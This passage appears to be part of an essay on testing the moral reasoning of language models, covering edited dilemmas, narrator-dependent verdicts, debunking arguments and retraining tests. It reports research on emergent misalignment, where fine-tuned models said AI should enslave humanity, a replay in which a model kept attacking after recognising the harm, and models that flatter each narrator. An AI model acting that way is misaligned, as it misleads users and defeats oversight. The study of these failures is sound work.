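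Adding consequences to a dilemma raises the same difficulty. *Right vs. Right* (2024) measured how often models changed their choice after learning that it would have bad consequences and the alternative good ones. Larger, more advanced models did so less often, which the study interpreted as evidence that they stick to moral principles regardless of outcomes. They may instead have given the new information too little weight. To distinguish these explanations, a tester could make the consequences steadily worse, since even people who put principles first usually make an exception to prevent a catastrophe.

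In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models chose the same option with and without a description of the consequences in 73 to 97 percent of dilemmas, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 84 of 100. The 16 changes could be errors, corrections or random variation. To tell these apart, the researchers would have needed to specify beforehand which consequences should reverse the verdict, and repeat each dilemma without changing it.

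### Raising the cost of doing right

Testers can also change how much someone must give up to do the right thing, when this gives them a motive to do wrong but no justification. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) tried a version of this with simulated agents that learn from rewards, rather than with language models. A tall agent could pick fruit from trees for a short agent that couldn't reach it. To help, the tall agent sometimes had to cross a desert where it could not eat, and the researchers widened the desert so that helping meant going longer without food.

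They trained three tall agents with different penalties for getting ahead of the short one:

reward in training = own reward − β × lead over the short agent

The tall agent's lead is based on recent rewards and counts as zero if it is behind. The agent with the largest penalty, β = 0.75, helped most as the desert widened. The agent with β = 0.25 stopped helping as soon as helping reduced its own reward.

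Persistence alone does not show a moral motive, because an inflexible agent would persist at anything. Mao and colleagues therefore also required evidence that the agent responds to costs when nothing moral is at stake. They did not run this control and drew no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition.

The same design would work for verdicts. A tester could ask a model whether a landlord must repair a boiler that is leaking poisonous gas into a tenant's flat, first when the repair costs $200 and then when it costs $400. The verdict should stay the same. She could then ask whether he should replace an ugly but harmless doormat at the same two prices, where the price might reasonably change the verdict. The sums have to be modest because a large enough burden can become morally relevant, as when someone who must cross a street to save a life may have no duty to cross a minefield to do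 it.

### One quarrel, two narrators

Most people who ask a model about a quarrel are on one side of it. To test whether the model's verdict depends on the facts or on who is asking, testers can present the same quarrel once from each party's side. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a model that sided with the narrator 44 percent of the time failed a test of this kind. The wording of the correct answer has to change between the two versions, unlike in an ordinary invariance test. If Anna was right, the model should tell her "you were right" and tell Ben "you were wrong".

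Testers can combine this with an edited pair by also changing who was at fault. Suppose Anna and Ben agreed to share the care of their child, and one of them broke the agreement. There are four versions, since either of them can be the narrator and either can be the one who broke it. Three models might side with the narrator this often:

| | Narrator kept the agreement | Narrator broke the agreement |
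|---|---|---|
| Follows the facts | 100% | 0% |
| Flatters every narrator | 100% | 100% |
| Does some of both | 95% | 45% |

The last model is sensitive to who broke the agreement, which changes its verdict by 50 percentage points. But in 40 to 45 percent of quarrels, it gives both Anna and Ben a verdict in their favor. If only one of them can be right, it misleads the other in each of those quarrels. Neither user would notice, because each sees only one answer.

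The test is fair only if both accounts contain the same facts. If Ben left out the agreement, as he might in real life, a verdict in his favor would reflect missing information rather than flattery. Testers should also allow the verdict that both people were partly at fault, since giving that verdict on both accounts is consistent.

### Naming a reason and responding to it

Zhu and Lazar think sceptics, including Haas and colleagues, underestimate current models. Besides rewriting the criteria in MoReBench, they had models write their own criteria for 100 of its dilemmas, as the human experts had done. The lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89 percent of what the experts had included. On the dilemmas where experts seemed most likely to have made points that models missed, eleven models' lists still contained more than twice as many unique points as the experts'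 lists.

This is good evidence that models can name morally relevant considerations. However, four much smaller models covered 81 to 86 percent, and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their ordinary answers to the same dilemmas, the small models satisfied the experts' criteria far less often than the large ones. A model's ability to list considerations is therefore weak evidence of how well it uses them.

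Edited pairs can test the connection if the tester asks for a verdict and the reasons that bear on it. Suppose a model condemns the surgeon whether the patient refused or requested the operation. If it lists the refusal as a reason in one version and the request in the other, it registered the change, but the change did not affect its verdict. If it lists the same reasons in both versions, it missed the change. A developer would need to correct these two faults differently.

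The gap between what a model answers and what it does can be even wider. In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking even after edits to its records led it to answer that an attack would harm a real person. A tester who scored only the answers would have concluded that the model was sensitive to the decisive fact.

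## Basic moral principles, which no edited case can test

When a tester changes "refused" to "requested" in the surgeon case, she changes a fact about the patient. The principle that operating on patients against their will is wrong stays the same in both versions, and she uses it to decide which verdicts are correct. The two versions can't show whether the model would have dropped the principle if it had been false.

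Suppose one model condemns causing needless pain to any creature, and another condemns it only when the victim is human. A tester writes two versions of a story about a farmer who castrates his pigs, one with an anaesthetic and one without. The first model condemns the farmer only in the version without anaesthetic, while the second calls both versions permissible. Each has applied its principle correctly. The two versions help the tester work out which principle each model follows, but the tester must already know whether the pain of pigs matters to say which model passed.

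### Why the principles could not have been false

Most philosophers hold that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If a nurse's lie was wrong, then any identical act in identical circumstances would be wrong too. Clarke-Doane and Baras infer that there are necessary truths of the form "any act with features F is wrong", where the list F may be infinitely long. So some basic principles could not have been false, though they may be too long to write down. "Suffering is bad" may be one of them, but the argument doesn't prove it.

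Hattiangadi (2018), in *Moral supervenience*, assumes that moral properties are not natural ones and rejects the starting point. Even if a trolley driver may kill one person to save five, we can conceive of a world with the same natural facts in which he may not. If such a world is possible, a basic principle could have been false. But the people there would have the same brains and upbringing as we do, so they would presumably still believe the principle, which would make our belief in it insensitive.

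On the majority view, sensitivity is instead trivial. If there are no possible situations where p is false, the standard account of counterfactuals counts "if p were false, S would not believe p" as true, because no possible situation could make it false. *Sensitivity, safety, and impossible worlds* (Melchior 2020) gives the example "If eight were larger than nine, then I would be three meters tall", which is true on this account. By the same reasoning, if "suffering is bad" is a necessary truth, someone who believes it because a coin landed heads has a sensitive belief.

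### The comparison with mathematics

Clarke-Doane (2015), in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, uses this point against debunkers. Joyce compared learning where moral beliefs come from to learning that one has taken a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Clarke-Doane objects that Napoleon could have won, and people who had taken the pill would still have believed that he lost. There is no corresponding possibility for a basic moral principle, because it could not have been false. This objection assumes that the principle is true, but debunkers usually allow that. An explanation of why eyesight is reliable also has to assume that there are things to see.

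Debunkers can reply that we should consider whatever is conceivable, not just what is possible. Street wrote that, as a purely conceptual matter, the normative truth might be anything. We can make some sense of the idea that suffering is good, and if it were, it seems that evolution would still have made us think it bad.

Clarke-Doane answers that this standard would discredit far too much. Some philosophers think that particles arranged like a rock don't make up a rock. If they were right, everyone would still believe in rocks. Belief in rocks is therefore insensitive by the wider standard, yet Street did not mean to threaten it. The same goes for arithmetic. As Hartry Field remarked, people would apparently have had the same mathematical beliefs even if the mathematical truths had been different. In *Explanationism vs Modalism in Debunking (and Theory Choice)*, Bhogal describes the result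 as a dilemma in which sensitivity is either trivially satisfied or an unreasonable demand.

Joyce accepted that his argument would be refuted if it also showed that belief in 1 + 1 = 2 was unjustified. He thought arithmetic was safe because we can't explain how the belief helped our ancestors without assuming that it is true. Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, disputes this. Suppose a man hides behind a bush with one lion to his left and another to his right. If he thinks that one and one make zero, he may walk out and be eaten. His mistake would be fatal because there is a lion on the left and a different lion on the right, which we can state in pure logic without mentioning numbers. Critics replied that facts about lions don't explain why the belief was useful in general. Clarke-Doane grants that the general logical principles needed to explain this may be as mysterious as arithmetic.

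Woods (2018), in *Mathematics, Morality, and Self-Effacement*, draws a different contrast between mathematics and morality. A debunker has to argue that one explanation of our beliefs is better than another, which requires mathematics, logic and the norm that we should believe the better explanation. Anyone who gave these up because of a debunking argument would lose her reason for giving them up. A debunking argument against morality has no moral premises, so it doesn't undermine itself in this way.

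This is a good reason to treat mathematics differently, but a tester still has nothing to measure. We can test a calculator without asking what it would display if 7 + 5 were not 12, but only because arithmetic has an undisputed answer key, which basic moral principles lack.

### Attempts to give the conditional content

Woods also objects that sensitivity and safety were designed for truths that could have been otherwise, and that they become almost trivial when applied to truths that could not. Several philosophers have tried to repair these conditions.

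Nozick accepted that beliefs in necessary truths are automatically sensitive and relied on his other condition, that the person would still believe the truth in slightly different circumstances. This excludes lucky guesses, because the person could easily have guessed something else. But Melchior imagines Damien, who was born into a satanic cult that teaches that any two three-digit numbers add up to 666. Damien believes that 352 + 314 = 666, which happens to be true, and he would have believed it in any similar situation. He meets Nozick's condition but doesn't know that the sum is correct.

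Duncan Pritchard proposed a wider test, similar to Williamson's stricter notion of safety, that covers everything the person might have come to believe by the same method. Damien fails it because his rule is wrong about nearly every other sum. However, Melchior describes another believer, René, who in 1950 accepts a list of all the theorems Fermat proved, plus Fermat's last theorem, then still unproved. The list contains no proofs, but everything on it is necessarily true, so René's method can't easily give him a false belief. It still seems wrong to say that he knows the last theorem. Roland and Cogburn, in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, also doubt that Pritchard's approach succeeds.

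Melchior prefers to let impossible situations count. People already seem to reason about them. For example, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared if Hobbes had squared the circle, and it seems false that they would have, even though squaring the circle is impossible. On this approach, Damien's belief is insensitive because he would have believed that the sum was 666 whatever it was. The approach works less well for safety, since it requires some impossible situations to be very similar to the actual one. Melchior admits that some philosophers will find this unacceptable.

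For moral principles, it is hard to say which impossible situation is the nearest. If suffering were not bad but everything else stayed the same, people would have the same nerves, parents and books, and would still think it bad. Everyone's belief would then be insensitive, however carefully they had reasoned. We could instead suppose that careful people would have noticed the difference, but this assumes that careful moral reasoning follows the truth, which is what the debunker questions. Arithmetic raises the same problem. Melchior holds that the beliefs of people who know a sum are sensitive, whereas Field's remark suggests that they are not. An experiment can't settle the matter, because nobody can put a subject in an impossible situation.

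### What could have been believed instead

We can still test whether a belief in a principle is safe, even if the principle could not have been false. Such a belief is unsafe only if the same method could easily have produced a different belief. For example, a method that could easily have produced either "the pain of animals matters" or "the pain of animals does not matter" could easily have produced a falsehood, whichever is true.

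If a share v of the outcomes of a method accept the principle and the rest reject it, then

truth ratio for that principle = v if the principle is true, 1 − v if it is false

If a method leads to acceptance of a principle 70 percent of the time, it is right about that principle either 70 or 30 percent of the time, depending on whether the principle is true. As with contradictory verdicts, this variation limits how reliable the method can be, but a method that always gives the same answer could still be wrong every time.

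We don't know how easily human beings could have had different moral beliefs. Darwin thought that if people had been reared under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would have considered it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Clarke-Doane replies that selection ruled out some alternatives, such as thinking it good to kill one's own offspring, but he concedes that this applies only to a core of moral beliefs.

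*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments in Ethics* (2014) argues that debunkers should focus on accidents of our ancestry. Whales have horizontal tails because of the animals they descend from, and our moral outlook may be arbitrary in the same way. *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism* concludes that we lack the evidence to choose between debunking and non-debunking accounts of how morality evolved, and suggests that this ignorance may itself support scepticism.

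The philosopher Yeo points out that experimenters can directly vary some causes of moral judgment, such as the order in which people read two cases, but cannot rerun human evolution. Developers can also vary a language model's training directly, by repeating it with changes, and see which principles remain.

### Retraining a model

A developer could run the test in four steps:

1. List the principles to be tested, and write cases in which the verdict depends on each. A model may say that suffering is bad while its verdicts ignore suffering, so the verdicts should count as well as the stated principle.
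2. Decide in advance what counts as accepting a principle, for example following it in at least 90 percent of the relevant cases.
3. Train the model repeatedly, varying one thing at a time: the random numbers that training starts from, a small part of the text, or the main language of the text. Then add models from other developers.
4. For each principle and each variation, count the models that accept it.

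Suppose the results are as follows:

| Principle | New random start | 1% of documents left out | Other languages | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering is bad | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Killing is worse than letting die | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 6 of 10 |
| Distance does not weaken a duty to help | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 5 of 10 |

Whether a model accepts the principle about distance depends on the random start, which has nothing to do with ethics. This way of training models therefore gets distance right in at most about 60 percent of runs. Acceptance of the principle about killing is stable until the language changes. The models accept the principle about suffering in every variation, so their acceptance looks safe if the principle is true, but 20 runs without a reversal are compatible with a reversal rate of up to 14 percent.

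The developer should also ask each model factual questions. If only the omitted documents explained that fish feel pain, a model trained without them might approve of a cruel way of fishing because it had the facts wrong, even though it would still accept that pain is bad.

Training a leading model from scratch dozens of times would be extremely expensive. Developers could use small models instead, but the results may not hold for large ones. They could also repeat only post-training, but that wouldn't show which principles depend on the pretraining text, since the text would be the same in every run.

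### Which changes count as easy?

A belief is unsafe only if the person or system could *easily* have ended up with a different one, and philosophers have no agreed measure of how easily that could happen. Starting the training from a new random state is clearly an easy change. So is leaving out 1 percent of the documents, if the developer had no particular reason to include them. A model trained entirely on the speeches of slave owners would probably defend slavery, but no ordinary developer comes close to training one that way by accident.

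Other cases are harder. A company that hires people to rate its model's answers could easily have hired them in another country, where raters might have rewarded different principles. If it chose the country because it trusted the moral views held there, it would deny that the choice was arbitrary. The description of the method matters here too. Retraining is the right test if the method is "training a model on human writing and then on human ratings", but if the method is "asking this finished model", retraining replaces the method and so doesn't test its safety. Someone deciding whether to trust this way of making moral advisers needs the broader description.

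Testers should therefore list the variations beforehand, say how likely each was to occur, and report the result for each one separately. A single survival rate would not distinguish a principle that depends on chance from one that changes only when somebody deliberately tries to change it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, can change its ethical answers far outside the subject of those examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The examples did not discuss ethics. Yet on a selection of open questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model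 gave no such answers.

In a control experiment, the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a class on computer security. The assistant's code was the same, but the broad change in the model's answers did not appear. Two sets of training data that differ only in the users' stated purpose can therefore lead to very different ethical answers.

Later work found the same effect with other data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about sports, and got harmful answers up to 40 percent of the time. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning an affected model on a few hundred good examples restored its earlier behaviour.

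These results do not establish that the models' basic principles are unsafe. It would take more than a small accident to train a model on thousands of examples of harmful conduct, although a developer who failed to check a collection of code might do so unknowingly. The OpenAI study also linked the effect to patterns inside the model that correspond to a malicious character. If the model has begun to answer as a villain would, it may be using a different method rather than reaching a new verdict by the old one. Testers could check whether it still correctly predicts what a decent person would say, though the cause makes little difference to a user who wants advice.

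### Agreement between models

If ten developers' models all accept a principle, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than ten independent judgments would be, because the models' similar training and overlapping moral principles make shared mistakes likely.

Evidence from other subjects supports this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

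Ten models would be worth roughly 1.6 independent ones if the correlation between their errors on moral principles were 0.6, by the same formula used for variants of a template: 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.6). Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If six models accept that killing is worse than letting die and four reject it, some of them are wrong, however similar their training was.

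Agreement does show that a principle doesn't depend on which developer trained the model, but it may still depend on what people happened to write. A developer could investigate this by training one model only on text from before 1800 and another on recent text. A principle that appeared only in the second model would depend on the period, though the comparison wouldn't show which period was right. Even a principle that appeared in both might come from something all human authors share, including their evolutionary history.

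### Values that systems inherit

Dale and Saad (2024) argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that this possibility matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on appropriate values. Many technical proposals aim to align AI with human preferences. But if natural selection shaped some of those preferences without regard to moral truth, a system that learned them perfectly would also learn the mistakes. Dale and Saad's examples include the tendency to favour our own species, which some philosophers trace to tribal instincts.

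Aiming at "whatever the true moral theory requires" doesn't avoid the problem, because choosing that aim is itself a value judgment, and a sufficiently broad debunking argument would apply to it too. Dale and Saad call the standing of such arguments extremely controversial and don't claim that they succeed. But they argue that even a doubtful argument can reasonably lower our confidence in a value, and so affect which values we should give a system. A system with slightly inaccurate values might still act tolerably well, but one with deeply mistaken values could cause a catastrophe even if it worked exactly as intended.

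Dale and Saad also expect capable systems to come across debunking arguments. A system that never encountered one in training might change its values when it encountered one in use. Training it to accept every such argument would be worse, and training it to accept only good ones would require a set of agreed examples, which doesn't exist. A system could also apply the reasoning to itself, since it would know that people had selected its values, often by methods that have little to do with moral truth. Dale and Saad think it is safer for a system to revise its values too little than too much, provided its overseers can correct it.

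They propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when a large majority or all of its members agree. In the simplest version, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a defender of moral rules and a defender of common sense. Researchers give them invented evidence that evolution explains the belief that early death is bad. The three then vote on whether to kill someone for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against prevents the killing.

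This would protect against an argument that misleads only some of the members, but much less against a mistake they all learned from the same source. Three copies of one model share all their pretraining. Dale and Saad suggest varying the members' design and training data as well as their instructions, and the retraining test could show whether the members' principles then differed. But if every member had learned from human writing to ignore the pain of pigs, they could vote unanimously for a cruel farm, and human overseers who had learned the same thing would see no reason to stop them.
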